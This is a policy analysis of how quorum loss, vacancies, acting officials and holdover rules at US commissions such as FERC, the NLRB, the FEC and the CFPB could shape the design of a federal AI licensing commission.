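Since *Slaughter*, a President can probably remove every member of a commission with executive power, but he still needs the Senate to confirm replacements. The Congressional Research Service points out that senators can therefore keep an agency from acting by confirming nobody.

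This restraint was visible in 2025, when the dismissals at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also deprived the President's own acting chair of the quorum she needed to withdraw guidance on workplace harassment that she opposed. She acknowledged that month that she could not withdraw it alone, and the commission did so only in January 2026, after the Senate had confirmed a third member. Likewise, the labor board lacked a quorum for nearly a year and could not overturn pro-union precedents. Even after it regained its quorum, its two Republicans were one short of the three votes that the board by custom requires to overturn a precedent, and they got the third only in August.

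The Senate's hold is stronger when the President's opponents control it. In November 2026, ten former FEC commissioners urged the Republican leader to confirm the two pending nominees before Democrats took over in January. They warned that the nominations could otherwise stall "indefinitely" (Greenwood, 2026, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*).

Refusing a nominee can stop an agency from acting, but it cannot make the agency enforce the law. A President who wants no enforcement can dismiss members until the agency lacks a quorum, which took only one dismissal at the labor board.

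A quorum can also lapse without anyone having to justify the result. The FEC lost its quorum at the end of April 2025, and the President named no replacements until February 2026. The Senate, which his party controlled, then took no action for months. Open enforcement cases doubled in a year, from 154 to 307. In its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), the FEC told a federal court that it could not even authorize lawyers to defend it in a new lawsuit.

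People disagree about how much harm such a pause does. In NPR's *The Federal Election Commission is down to 2 members*, Bradley Smith, a former FEC chairman, called it a misconception that offenders would escape, since the commission has years to bring a case. That was a fair answer early in the lapse, but Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that by December 2026 about a third of the backlog was nearing the five-year limit for civil penalties. A late fine also cannot change a past election, just as a late order from an AI oversight body cannot recall published model weights.

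Losing a quorum does not stop all of an agency's work. When the CPSC regained its quorum, its acting chairman boasted of record enforcement results in the President's second term, although the agency had spent about a year of that term without a quorum. The boast may be exaggerated, but the quorum rule restrained only actions that needed a vote. Whatever the statute lets the chair or the staff do alone will continue under the President's control.

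The best starting point for a five-seat AI commission is a quorum of three, set by statute, with a narrow exception that lets two members act. For six months after membership falls to two, the remaining members could order tests and extend an emergency suspension, but could not waive a test or write a rule. The exception should also apply when membership rises to two from one or none, a case the CPSC's statute does not cover.

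Each decision by two members could lapse 90 days after the quorum returns unless the full commission ratifies it. In a 1990s case, the D.C. Circuit accepted this kind of ratification after the FEC corrected its unlawful membership and reapproved an enforcement action. The deadline would force the new members to review what the two had done, and a developer under an order would know by when the order would end or become permanent.

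## Filling empty seats and naming acting officials

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 (the Vacancies Act) governs who may temporarily do a job that requires Senate confirmation. Because of this law, directors usually get acting replacements and commissioners do not.

### How the Vacancies Act works

The Act applies when the holder of such a job in an executive agency "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable" to do it. The list doesn't mention firing, and some lawyers have argued that the Act doesn't cover it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2026), the wording looks broad enough to include firings. An AI statute could remove the doubt by mentioning them.

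Three kinds of people may serve as acting officials. The "first assistant", usually the top deputy, takes the job automatically unless the President chooses someone else. The President may instead pick an official whom the Senate has confirmed to another post, or a senior employee who worked at the agency for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy. A President therefore can't immediately make an AI company's executive an acting director, but can choose a confirmed official from elsewhere in government, who may already have a full-time job, as Russell Vought did when he ran the CFPB.

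A person the President has nominated for the permanent job generally cannot serve as the acting official while the nomination is pending. GAO's *FAQs on the Vacancies Act* gives the exceptions, which mostly concern first assistants.

An acting official may serve for 210 days from the start of the vacancy, and changing the acting official does not restart the count. If the job is vacant when a new President takes office, or falls vacant in the next 60 days, the limit is in effect 300 days. If the President nominates someone, acting service may continue while the nomination is before the Senate, and for another 210 days if the Senate rejects or returns it or the President withdraws it. A second nomination has the same effect, but a third does not extend acting service.

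Suppose the director of an AI agency resigns on 1 March in the second year of a President's term. The first 210 days of acting service end in late September, when the President nominates a replacement. The Senate does not act on the nomination and returns it on 3 January, because under its rules nominations lapse at the end of a session unless senators unanimously agree to keep them. The return allows another 210 days of acting service, to about 1 August, when the President makes a second nomination. The Senate returns that one the next January, and the last 210 days end around 1 August of the fourth year. Acting directors will have run the agency for 29 months.

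Under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, if someone serves unlawfully as an acting officer, their acts have no legal force and nobody can ratify them later, but only when the acts are duties that a statute or regulation requires that officer, "and only that officer", to perform. Several appeals courts take this to mean duties that the officer could not have delegated. One of them conceded that the Act's reach is then "vanishingly small", since agency heads can delegate nearly everything. Some trial judges have instead included any duty that the law assigns to one office alone, even if the officer could delegate it. A drafter can settle the question for an AI agency by listing the duties that the director may not delegate, such as waiving a mandatory test. However, nobody can then perform those duties when the agency has no lawful director.

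The penalty also works better against strict officials than against lenient ones, because someone injured by an official's action must sue to enforce it. A developer will sue over a refused license. But if an acting director who is serving unlawfully approves a dangerous model, the developer has no reason to sue, and the people at risk may struggle to show the injury a court requires.

GAO provides the other check by reporting overlong service to Congress. In March 2018 it reported that Nancy Berryhill had stayed too long as acting head of the Social Security Administration, and she soon returned to her regular post. Appeals courts later held that acting service can resume when the President sends the Senate a nominee, even after the 210-day limit has passed.

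### Why a commission seat stays empty

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act's rules for naming acting officials do not cover members of a multi-member body that governs an "independent establishment". The Act separately excludes commissioners of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), probably because FERC sits inside the Department of Energy. An AI commission inside the Commerce Department might therefore fall outside the general exclusion, and a President could try to fill it with acting members. The statute creating the commission should specify whether the Act applies.

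In 2025, President Trump tried to name acting members to the boards of two small foreign-aid agencies, the Inter-American Foundation and the US African Development Foundation. Government lawyers argued that the Constitution itself gives the President this power. Trial judges in both cases rejected the argument and treated the acting member's decisions as void, but the Congressional Research Service reported in April 2026 that appeals were continuing. If a higher court accepted the argument, a President could staff an AI commission with people the Senate had never examined.

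The Constitution lets a President fill vacancies while the Senate is in recess. These appointments last until the end of the Senate's next session. President Obama used this power in January 2012 to put three members on the NLRB, which otherwise had only two members. The Senate was on a long break but met every three days for sessions in which it did almost no business. The Board then ruled against Noel Canning, a soft-drink distributor in Washington State, in a dispute with a union. The company argued that the Board had lacked a quorum because the appointments were invalid.

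In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), all nine justices ruled for the company, Noel Canning. The majority held that the Senate is in session when it says it is, as long as it could do business, and that a recess of less than ten days is normally too short for a recess appointment. The ruling cast doubt on the National Labor Relations Board's decisions from January 2012 to August 2013, when the Board regained a full set of confirmed members. The Senate can now block recess appointments by meeting for a few seconds every three days, and it has done so under majorities of both parties.

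### Holdover rules

Because acting members are unavailable and recess appointments are blocked, a holdover clause is the main way to keep a commission seat occupied. The four commissions with the most useful precedents each have a different holdover rule.

| Commission | Term | How long a member may stay after the term ends |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | 7 years | Until a successor takes office, with no limit |
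| FERC | 5 years | Until a successor takes office or that session of Congress ends, about six months |
| NLRB | 5 years | Not at all |
| CPSC | 7 years | Until a successor takes office, for up to one year |

The NLRB's rule is the riskiest for continuity, and it is the reason the Board fell to a single member in August 2025.

A limit on how long commissioners can stay after their terms expire, such as FERC's, lets senators remove a commissioner by not acting on a renomination. FERC chairman Richard Glick's term ended in June 2022, and President Biden renominated him. Senator Joe Manchin, a fellow Democrat who chaired the responsible committee, declined to hold a hearing. Glick had to leave when the congressional session ended in January 2023, which left the commission split two to two.

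Without a limit, a holdover can last longer than the term. Ellen Weintraub's term on the Federal Election Commission, which has a rule like the FTC's, ended in 2007, but she stayed until President Trump dismissed her in early 2025. Presidents had little reason to seek a replacement while the seat was occupied.

A holdover clause would help the invented commission from the discussion of quorums. With a quorum of three and no holdovers, it spent 12 of its 72 months unable to act and another three with only one party's members deciding. If members could stay for up to a year after their terms ended, the second Party B member would remain through month 60 and the last Party A member would stay beyond that. The commission would lack a quorum only in months 61 to 63, and one party's members would never decide alone. If members could stay indefinitely, it would never lack a quorum. All this assumes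 that neither President dismisses a holdover. Since *Slaughter*, a holdover clause can keep seats filled when appointments are delayed, but it can't stop a President from emptying them.

### Rulings on who may act

Presidents have often tried to stretch the Vacancies Act, and courts have usually stopped them, though seldom quickly. Lafe Solomon, a longtime NLRB employee, became its acting general counsel in June 2010. President Obama nominated him for the permanent job about six months later, and he stayed on as acting general counsel. His office brought a case against SW General, an Arizona ambulance company that had stopped paying bonuses to its long-serving staff. The company argued that Solomon could not serve in an acting role while he was the nominee. The government replied that this bar applied only to first assistants, as the executive branch had read the law for years. In *NLRB v.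 SW General* (2017), the Supreme Court held by six votes to two that the bar applies to all three kinds of acting official, so the Board's order against the company did not stand.

After the director of the federal immigration-benefits agency resigned in June 2019, the administration created the post of principal deputy director, declared it the first assistant's post, and gave it to Ken Cuccinelli, a former attorney general of Virginia from outside the agency. He immediately became acting director, then cut the time that asylum seekers had to prepare for their first interview, and several of them sued. In *L.M.-M. v. Cuccinelli* (2020), a trial judge found that Cuccinelli had never served as an assistant to anyone, because his post would disappear as soon as the agency had a permanent director. The judge set aside the shorter deadlines and the decisions against the asylum seekers who had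 sued.

The Justice Department used similar methods in 2025 to keep the President's choices in charge of US attorneys' offices, which handle federal prosecutions in each district. After Alina Habba, Trump's former personal lawyer, finished a 120-day interim appointment in New Jersey, the department made her first assistant and delegated to her all the powers of the vacant post. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, rejected both steps in December 2025. It held that only the first assistant in office when the vacancy arises takes over automatically, and that the department cannot use a general power to delegate to give someone all the powers of a US attorney. Habba resigned, and the department divided the job among three officials, an arrangement that a trial judge rejected in March 2026.

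Two more appeals courts ruled in August 2026. One found that Sigal Chattah had unlawfully led the Nevada office for more than a year (Knutson, 2026, *Appeals court rules Nevada's top federal prosecutor was unlawfully appointed*). The other found that John Sarcone was serving unlawfully in northern New York when he subpoenaed the state's attorney general, Letitia James, so his investigations of her could not go forward (Hausmann, 2026, *Acting U.S. attorney was serving illegally when he subpoenaed Letitia James*). The second court put its ruling on hold in September while the government sought review.

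In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Sauer, Duva and colleagues asked the Supreme Court, on the government's behalf, to decide two questions: whether someone who becomes first assistant after a vacancy arises may serve as the acting official, and whether a department may delegate all of the vacant post's delegable duties to someone who may not serve in that role. If the government wins on the first question, a President could dismiss an AI agency's director, appoint an outsider as deputy and have that person running the agency the same day. An AI statute can settle that question for its own agency by allowing a deputy to become acting director only if they were already deputy when the vacancy arose.

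### Two successions at the CFPB

Under the CFPB's statute, the deputy director "shall" act when the director is absent or unavailable. On 24 November 2017 Richard Cordray, the departing director, made his chief of staff, Leandra English, deputy director and resigned, expecting her to take over. President Trump named Mick Mulvaney acting director the same evening, and on Monday morning both she and Mulvaney claimed to run the bureau. English sued, and the trial judge in *English v. Trump* ruled against her in November 2017 and again in January 2018. He held that the bureau's statute and the Vacancies Act both applied, so the President could override the statute's default. Trump nominated Kathy Kraninger in June 2018, just before Mulvaney's 210-day limit as acting director ran out, and English dropped her appeal the next month. Mulvaney stayed until the Senate confirmed Kraninger that December.

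Trump used the time limits more aggressively in his second term. He dismissed Rohit Chopra on 1 February 2025, within 60 days of the inauguration, so the basic limit ran to late November. He nominated Jonathan McKernan that February but withdrew the nomination after choosing him for a Treasury job. In November, as the limit approached, he nominated Stuart Levenbach, a budget-office official with no background in consumer finance. The administration openly described the nomination as a technical step to keep Vought in place.

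Vought's authority ended on 1 August 2026, the date given in advance in *Awaiting the CFPB's next act ahead of Vought's departure* (Wolak, 2026). That was 210 days after the Senate's session ended on 3 January with Levenbach unconfirmed. Trump had announced Brian Johnson's nomination in June, but it could not extend Vought's service because it was the third for the same vacancy. The limit on nominations did end his service, but only after almost 18 months.

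The bureau still had no confirmed director. The Vacancies Act apparently no longer authorized an acting director, so Mark Paoletta, the next to hold that role, most likely served under the deputy-director clause on which English had relied. That clause has no time limit, and courts have so far let officials serve indefinitely under similar ones. Johnson was still waiting for a vote in early December, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director* (2026), urged senators to confirm him. By then the bureau had gone 22 months without a confirmed director.

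### The wait for a Senate vote

The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies federal management, found that the average time from nomination to confirmation rose from a little over two months under President Reagan to more than six under President Biden. Recent nominees to regulatory bodies have waited about that long or longer. The two Republicans who restored the labor board's quorum waited five months, Johnson has waited almost six, and the two FEC nominees have waited about ten.

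Democrats had been forcing a separate Senate vote on almost every nominee. In September 2025, Republicans tried to shorten the wait by changing Senate practice so that senators could confirm a whole list of nominees for posts below Cabinet level in one vote. The first list had 48 names, and one in October had 107. The change saves time on the Senate floor but none in committee, where some nominees wait longest. It also weakens scrutiny, because a senator with doubts about one nominee to an AI commission would have to vote against dozens of unrelated nominees to record those doubts.

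From January 2027, Democrats will decide which nominees get hearings and votes, and they can keep holding the short sessions that prevent recess appointments. They will have much less power over an agency with one head than over a commission. If a director resigned in January 2027, the President could keep acting officials in charge for the remaining two years of the presidential term by making two nominations.

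If Congress distrusts the President, the best remaining argument for a commission is that the Senate can keep the President's allies from reaching a quorum by blocking a commissioner. When the Senate blocks the nominee for a single director, the President chooses an acting director instead.

### CAISI's directors in 2026

CAISI's director does not need Senate confirmation, so none of the Vacancies Act's limits apply. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. While he was still onboarding, it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Anthropic was then in an open dispute with the Pentagon, which may have counted against Burns, but an official said only that the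 department had decided to move in a different direction.

Fall resigned in July, and Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher on the center's staff, left at about the same time. The Vacancies Act does not cover the director's post, so the department can leave an acting director in the job indefinitely. If the Act did apply, NIST's head, Arvind Raman, could have served as acting director only until about mid-February 2027 unless the President nominated someone.

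The informal process let the department replace Burns within days, when the Senate would have taken months. But if the director could refuse a license, a developer could lobby for a friendlier replacement, and the department would not have to explain the change to anyone.

### Clauses to choose from

The statute can provide that when the director's post falls vacant for any reason, including dismissal, the deputy acts as director if they have been deputy for at least 90 days. The clause must say that it applies "notwithstanding" the Vacancies Act, as the Homeland Security Act does. Without that word, the President can override the clause, as he did in *English*. The 90-day requirement prevents a departing director from choosing a successor on their last afternoon, as Cordray did. The clause should also set an end date, because nobody knows how long an unconfirmed official may constitutionally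 run an agency. The clause cannot stop a President from dismissing the deputy first.

A holdover clause that lets members stay for up to one year after their terms expire, as at the CPSC, is about right for a commission, since the average confirmation takes half that time. The clause does not cover members who resign or die, and the President can dismiss a holdover. It also does not require the President to nominate anyone from the other party, so that party's seats will still become vacant, only a year later.

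Courts are unlikely to order a President to nominate someone, so a nomination deadline needs an automatic consequence. For example, an acting director could lose the power to waive tests or exempt developers if the President nominates nobody within 120 days. A President can avoid this by nominating a placeholder like Levenbach. A fixed limit on acting service, such as 300 days regardless of pending nominations, would prevent that tactic but may leave the agency without a head.

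Congress could bar anyone who worked for an AI developer, or held its shares, in the previous two years from serving as acting director. It has a stronger legal basis for this rule than for rules about permanent appointees, because courts have so far found that acting officials get their authority only from statutes. The Vacancies Act already excludes people who come straight from a company, so the bar would matter mainly for people who recently joined the agency's staff. It would exclude some of the best-qualified candidates, and would have excluded Burns. It would not cover an acting director who hopes to join a developer afterwards, or one who takes instructions from the White House.

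## Deciding what happens when the body cannot act

Even a commission with good succession rules will sometimes have too few members to decide anything, and developers will keep submitting models in the meantime. If the law requires the commission's approval, those models are blocked by default, but if the law only gives the commission a set number of days to object, they are allowed once that time runs out.

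FERC must approve some actions before they can go ahead, while others take effect unless it acts. A company needs FERC's certificate before it builds an interstate gas pipeline. But a power company's new wholesale rates take effect 60 days after it files them, and new gas rates after 30 days, unless the commission steps in.

### FERC's lapse in 2017

Two of FERC's five seats were empty when President Trump first took office. Both had belonged to Republicans, and President Obama had nominated nobody to fill them, so the three remaining members, all Democrats, were just enough for a quorum. On 25 January 2017 Trump replaced Norman Bay as chairman with Cheryl LaFleur. Bay announced the next day that he would resign on 3 February. The resignation was customary, but The Texas Lawbook reported that its speed surprised the staff and the companies FERC regulates.

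FERC's commissioners had eight days to prepare for the loss of their quorum. They approved several large pipelines, including Atlantic Sunrise in Pennsylvania, and on the last day they issued the *Order Delegating Further Authority to Staff in Absence of Quorum* (2017), which followed a similar order from 1993.

| Matter | Treatment during the lapse |
|---|---|
| Rate changes | Staff could let them take effect subject to refund, or also send them to a hearing |
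| Waivers of a company's published terms | Staff could decide if nobody objected |
| Settlements | Staff could accept them if nobody objected |
| Deadlines | Staff could extend them where a statute allowed it |
| Requests to reconsider a decision | Waited for a quorum |
| Certificates for gas pipelines and export terminals | Waited, though staff could review environmental effects and draft orders |
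| Utility mergers and new rules | Waited |

If nobody had acted, the review-window rule would have let a rate increase take effect with no refunds and no right of appeal. The order's refund condition let customers get their money back if the restored commission found the rate unjust. Safety inspections of gas terminals and dams did not depend on the order. The commissioners reasoned that inspections could continue under the law on government shutdowns, which permits work whose suspension would imminently threaten life or property. FERC's solicitor could also defend the agency in court without a vote, which the FEC's lawyers could not do in 2026.

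Pipelines had no such workaround. The Congressional Research Service's *The Loss of Quorum at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* counted almost 60 major projects pending that February. NEXUS, a $2 billion pipeline from Ohio to Michigan, had the most visible delay. The staff finished its environmental review in November 2016, but the commission did not approve the project until 25 August 2017. Two other large projects, Mountain Valley and Atlantic Coast, probably lost little time, because the staff completed their environmental reviews during the lapse and the commission approved both that October.

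Colette Honorable left when her term ended on 30 June, so LaFleur spent over a month as the only member. The Senate confirmed two Republicans in early August, and FERC regained its quorum on 10 August when the second, Robert Powelson, took office. The staff's extra powers ended within 14 days of that date, as the order required.

### Rates that took effect on a tie

A commission can also fail to decide even when it has a quorum. In February 2014 ISO New England, which runs the region's power grid, held an auction that pays power plants to be available three years later. The total cost rose to about $3 billion, from about $1 billion the year before. The owner of Brayton Point, a large plant in Massachusetts, had kept it out of the auction, and critics suspected that it wanted to raise the price its other plants would receive. Two of FERC's four members would have accepted the results and two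 wanted a closer look, so the commission issued no order, and the results took effect in September when the deadline for FERC to act passed.

The consumer group Public Citizen and Connecticut officials went to court, but in *Public Citizen v. FERC* (2016) the D.C. Circuit dismissed their case because courts review agency actions, and the deadlocked commission had not acted. The judges wrote that if this was unfair to the people paying the bill, Congress would have to provide the remedy.

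In 2018 Congress amended the Federal Power Act to settle what happens when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission cannot act on a proposed rate change. If the commissioners are split two to two, or lack a quorum, when the 60-day deadline passes, the law treats their failure to act as an order accepting the change. Each commissioner must put a written explanation on the record. Opponents can ask the commission to reconsider, and if it still cannot act within 30 days, they can go to court.

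A 2021 proposal by PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, tested the amendment. PJM wanted to relax a price floor that made it harder for state-subsidized plants, such as wind and nuclear, to win its auctions. Two Democratic commissioners supported the change, two Republicans opposed it, and the fifth seat was empty, so the change took effect that September. Power producers and two state regulators sued. In December 2023 the Third Circuit upheld the change. It applied the same standard it would use for an ordinary order and looked to the commissioners' statements for their reasons.

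The opponents got court review, but the new rule had been in force for 26 months by then. The 2018 amendment doesn't change who wins a tie. On a four-member commission with a review window, an applicant needs two votes and its opponents need three. Under an approval rule, those numbers are reversed.

A statute can also break ties by giving the chair a second vote, though that gives a President's chosen chair even more power. Or it can let the staff's recommendation stand, much as a lower court's ruling stands when the Supreme Court divides evenly. Because the chair usually directs the staff, this too could in effect give the chair a second vote. An AI statute could reduce that risk by requiring the chief examiner to publish the recommendation before the members vote.

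### FERC's position since Slaughter

FERC has had all five members since October 2025, and FERC's *Commission Members* lists them.

| Member | Party | Term ends in June |
|---|---|---|
| David Rosner | Democrat | 2027 |
| Lindsay See | Republican | 2028 |
| Judy Chang | Democrat | 2029 |
| Laura Swett (chair) | Republican | 2030 |
| David LaCerte | Republican | 2031 |

President Trump shaped FERC's membership well before *Slaughter*. Willie Phillips, a Democrat, resigned in 2025 at Trump's request, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Trump nominates LeCerte to FERC, giving regulator a Republican majority* (2025). Trump also declined to renominate the Republican chairman, Mark Christie. The Senate confirmed Swett and LaCerte by 51 votes to 47. S&P Global noted that a February 2025 executive order already required independent agencies to send major rules to the White House for review.

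The President could now end FERC's quorum by dismissing three members, but he has dismissed none. *Supreme Court tees up new test of FERC's political independence* (Farah, 2026) reports that Swett said the commission's duties had not changed, and that LaCerte said a commissioner who would give in for fear of being fired probably didn't deserve the job.

Christie agreed with the ruling but wondered whether the White House would now tell FERC how to decide a rate case. FERC is supposed to decide such cases only on the evidence presented, and its rules bar private contacts about them with outsiders. Christie's main fear was that lobbyists would go to the administration instead of to FERC. Swett replied that the ban on private contacts rests on due process and survives *Slaughter*, but Ari Peskoe of Harvard could imagine a President arguing that it cannot constitutionally apply to him. An AI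 licensing statute should require the commission to publish any contact from the White House about a pending application, because a disclosure rule would be easier to defend than a ban.

FERC's recent decisions don't settle whether the ruling has changed its behavior. Days before the ruling, the commission told grid operators to fix their rules on data centers but stopped short of what the administration wanted (Sorg and Paullin 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules on Data Centers*). In October it rejected most of PJM's plan to curtail big new power users that do not bring matching generation, because it found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Those are ordinary legal grounds, but the result also suits an administration that wants data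 centers built quickly.

The Senate confirmed LaCerte for a second term at FERC in May 2026, six weeks before his first one ended, while the FEC waited most of the year for a quorum. One likely reason is that a FERC without a quorum would hold up pipelines that the administration and the gas industry want, whereas an FEC without one mostly spares the people it investigates. FERC lost its quorum in 2017 despite this incentive, but the incentive should make a long vacancy less likely.

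### An AI commission with no quorum for six months

Suppose developers submit two frontier models a month to an AI commission, on the 10th and the 25th. The commission loses its quorum on 1 January and regains it on 1 July, with two models from December still undecided. For simplicity, every month has 30 days.

| | Approval rule | 30-day review window |
|---|---|---|
| Models released without a decision | 0 | 12 |
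| Models waiting on 1 July | 14 | 2 |
| Longest wait by 1 July | 200 days | 20 days |

Under the approval rule, nobody can release a new model for six months. If the restored commission then decides four applications a month while two new ones arrive, it needs another seven months to clear the backlog of 14 models, and some of them will be obsolete by then.

Under the 30-day window, both December models and all ten submitted from January to May go on sale without a decision. The new members can still review the two submitted in June, but they have only ten days for one and 25 for the other. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a 30-day review.

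Even if the average model is harmless, a developer that expects the commission to object to a particular model can wait to submit it until the seats are empty. The window rule therefore helps the developer with the most dangerous model more than any other, since the commission would have approved a safe one anyway.

The approval rule also benefits some parties when the commission lacks a quorum. Companies with approved models on the market keep their customers, while a start-up waiting to release its first model earns nothing and may run out of money. Foreign developers outside the commission's jurisdiction benefit too. If the law covers only public release, a large company can keep using its unreleased model internally, including to build the next one. A President also gains bargaining power, because companies that need a quorum will offer something to get one.

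Under an approval rule, the industry has good reason to press the President and the Senate to fill the seats, as energy companies did in 2017. Under a review window, the industry can tolerate empty seats, and the people exposed to unreviewed models are rarely organized enough to press for appointments.

OpenAI proposed a version of the window rule in June 2026. Its blueprint for a federal framework would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release but would not let it block them. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or computers, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), who reviewed the plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that such a system "binds least when capacity is thinnest" and gives developers automatic permission when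 the regulator is busy. She suggested matching the budget to the number of evaluations, or replacing the automatic permission with a time-limited extension. She acknowledged that OpenAI's design prevents a single government censor from standing between a company and its customers.

Her criticism is right about an overloaded agency. It matters somewhat less for CAISI as OpenAI imagines it, because a missed deadline would deprive the public of a published evaluation rather than a veto. But a fixed extension would not be enough for a commission without a quorum. Adding 30 days to the window in the example would still allow ten models to be released without a decision. Either the extension has to last until the quorum returns, which turns the window into an approval rule, or someone else has to be able to decide.

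### Letting the staff decide

Career staff are the obvious substitute, since they have already done the tests, but it is less clear how much they may lawfully do without members. Scheduling hearings, granting extensions and opening investigations carry little risk because they are not final decisions, according to JD Supra's *The Validity of Substantive Delegation Orders by FERC Staff*. FERC stayed fairly close to that limit in 2017, when almost everything its staff could approve was either uncontested or open to correction later.

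FERC supported its order with four appeals court rulings that let the labor board's staff keep working while the Board lacked a quorum. In one of these, *UC Health v. NLRB* (2015), the D.C. Circuit upheld a union election run by a regional director. But the court partly deferred to the Board's reading of its statute, and the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024. *New Process Steel* left the Board's delegations to staff undisturbed but did not rule that they were valid. A new AI agency should have its staff's powers written into the statute.

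The Constitution also requires, under *Arthrex*, that a Senate-confirmed official be able to review what unconfirmed officials decide. A staff decision should therefore be provisional, and any affected party should be able to bring it to the members once they have a quorum. If the lapse lasts for years, a developer could argue that staff decisions are in effect final, and no court has said how long such a lapse may last.

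Even letting staff extend deadlines can do harm. Landowners along the Atlantic Sunrise pipeline asked FERC to reconsider the approval it had issued on the day it lost its quorum. By statute, 30 days of silence counts as a refusal and lets the objectors sue. But in March 2017 the staff gave the commission more time, with no end date, so the landowners could not get their challenge heard in court. The members did not rule until December, after construction had begun. In *Allegheny Defense Project v. FERC* (2020), the D.C. Circuit held that FERC cannot put off court review in this way. An AI statute should let a developer or an objector go to court as soon as a staff decision takes effect, without waiting for the members.

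The commissioners had time to write their delegation order in 2017 because Bay gave them notice, but a dismissal by email would leave no time to write one. Members who fear dismissal might also hesitate to sign a delegation that the White House dislikes. A delegation written into the statute that takes effect automatically when the quorum is lost avoids both problems.

During a lapse, the remaining chair or an acting official chosen by the President directs the staff's work and can reassign anyone who displeases them. The delegation should therefore favor caution, letting staff order tests, impose conditions and put a release on hold, but not waive a test or exempt a developer.

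### Courts, emergency orders and rules already in force

Automatic court review, modeled on the 2018 amendment, is easy to add and gives someone a way to challenge a body's failure to act. It would work less well for AI than it does for electricity, because Connecticut's customers could show a court a higher bill, while people at risk from an unreviewed model have nothing comparable. The court would also have little to review if no commissioner was left to write a statement, so a statute should require the staff to publish their test results when a review window closes. Two years is also far too long to wait for a ruling, so the law should allow a judge to stop a release while the case continues.

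The quickest fallback is an emergency power held by one official, which the FRONTIER Act includes. It should be available when a model is already in use and the danger is immediate, because staff holds only stop new releases. A commission's chair could order a 14-day suspension, but someone else must decide whether to extend it when the commission has no majority. A federal judge could do so after hearing from the developer, as judges do with temporary restraining orders, which also normally last up to 14 days. If every seat is empty, the statute has to let someone else issue the order, such as the chief examiner. The power is useful only if its holder is willing to use it, and a President who prefers inaction can choose someone who isn't.

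Continuing to apply rules already in force is the least drastic fallback and the hardest to sabotage. Pipelines that FERC approved before it lost its quorum in February 2017 kept operating under the same conditions. An AI commission could likewise publish fixed tests for common dangers while it has a quorum. During a lapse, staff could clear any model that passed them all, because applying a published standard leaves them little to decide. However, a test written in January may miss an ability that appears in May, and nobody can add a new test without a quorum. The statute should also say that no rule expires during a lapse, because a sunset date could otherwise remove the tests while staff are relying on them.

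Together, these pieces create a default that depends on what the staff find. If a model passes every published test, it may go on sale after 30 days, whether or not the commission has a quorum. If it fails one, or shows a dangerous ability that the tests don't cover, the staff can hold it until the members return, and the developer can go straight to court. In the example, if two of the 14 models fail, the other 12 still go out on time.

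A developer that disputes a hold could be allowed a limited release in the meantime, much as FERC let rates take effect subject to refund. The company would offer the model only through its own servers, to customers it has identified, and withdraw it if the restored commission refused approval. This option should not cover publishing the model's weights.

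## Giving work to bodies the President does not control

The staff who keep an agency running without a quorum still work under someone the President can dismiss. Congress can assign part of the work to bodies he does not control, such as private testers, a self-regulatory organization or the states. Each of these has its own seats to fill and its own voting rules. Federal law most readily accepts private bodies that cannot force a company to do anything.

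### Measuring and deciding

Freedman argues that *Slaughter* is fatal to AI oversight only if the same body measures what a model can do and how dangerous it is, and also decides how safe is safe enough and which failures should bring a fine or a halt. He would leave the decisions to elected officials and move the measuring as far from politics as possible. CAISI would set measurement standards and check evaluations, while government-accredited private testers called independent verification organizations (IVOs) would do much of the testing. He says IVOs, like financial auditors, would hold no government power because they would only measure.

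This plan does not require a President to act on a finding. An unsigned comment below Freedman's article points to the Commerce Department's June action against Anthropic, when officials acted on one reported jailbreak and would probably not have waited for testers to agree. Officials could also leave a model on sale after testers found it dangerous. The comment adds that auditors can be independent because law and liability back them, whereas Freedman wants IVOs to rely on "earned credibility". The objection is fair, because investors can sue an auditor who signs false accounts, and a public company cannot file its annual report without an audit. An AI tester's report has no such legal force unless a statute provides it.

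Freedman's best reply is that Congress, the states and the public can all act on the same findings, so no single office can suppress them. That works only if the findings are released. CAISI is a poor place to collect them, since it sits inside the Commerce Department and has changed directors repeatedly this year. A statute could send every report to Congress and the states on the day CAISI receives it. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does part of this by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive certain reports.

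Measuring also involves politics, because someone has to choose what to measure. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public would not trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

### How FINRA works

FINRA has much more power than a tester. Almost every firm that sells securities to the American public must join FINRA, which writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. It is a private nonprofit corporation funded mostly by its members' fees.

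Neither the President nor the SEC appoints FINRA's governors. FINRA's by-laws allow 16 to 25 governors and require public governors to outnumber industry governors. Member firms elect most of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, mid-size and large firms. The board appoints the public governors from candidates its nominating committee proposes. A quorum is a majority of the governors and must include at least half of the public governors.

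These rules protect the public majority less than they seem to. Suppose a board has 11 public governors, ten industry governors and a chief executive. If six public governors and all the others attend, the meeting has a quorum, but the industry governors outnumber the public governors by ten to six. An AI body could prevent this by requiring a majority of all its public governors, present or not, to approve any decision that relaxes a test.

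The SEC supervises FINRA closely. It must approve most rule changes, can rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative, and hears appeals from firms that FINRA punishes. The President has no say over who sits on FINRA's board, but SEC commissioners whom he can probably dismiss can overturn the board's decisions.

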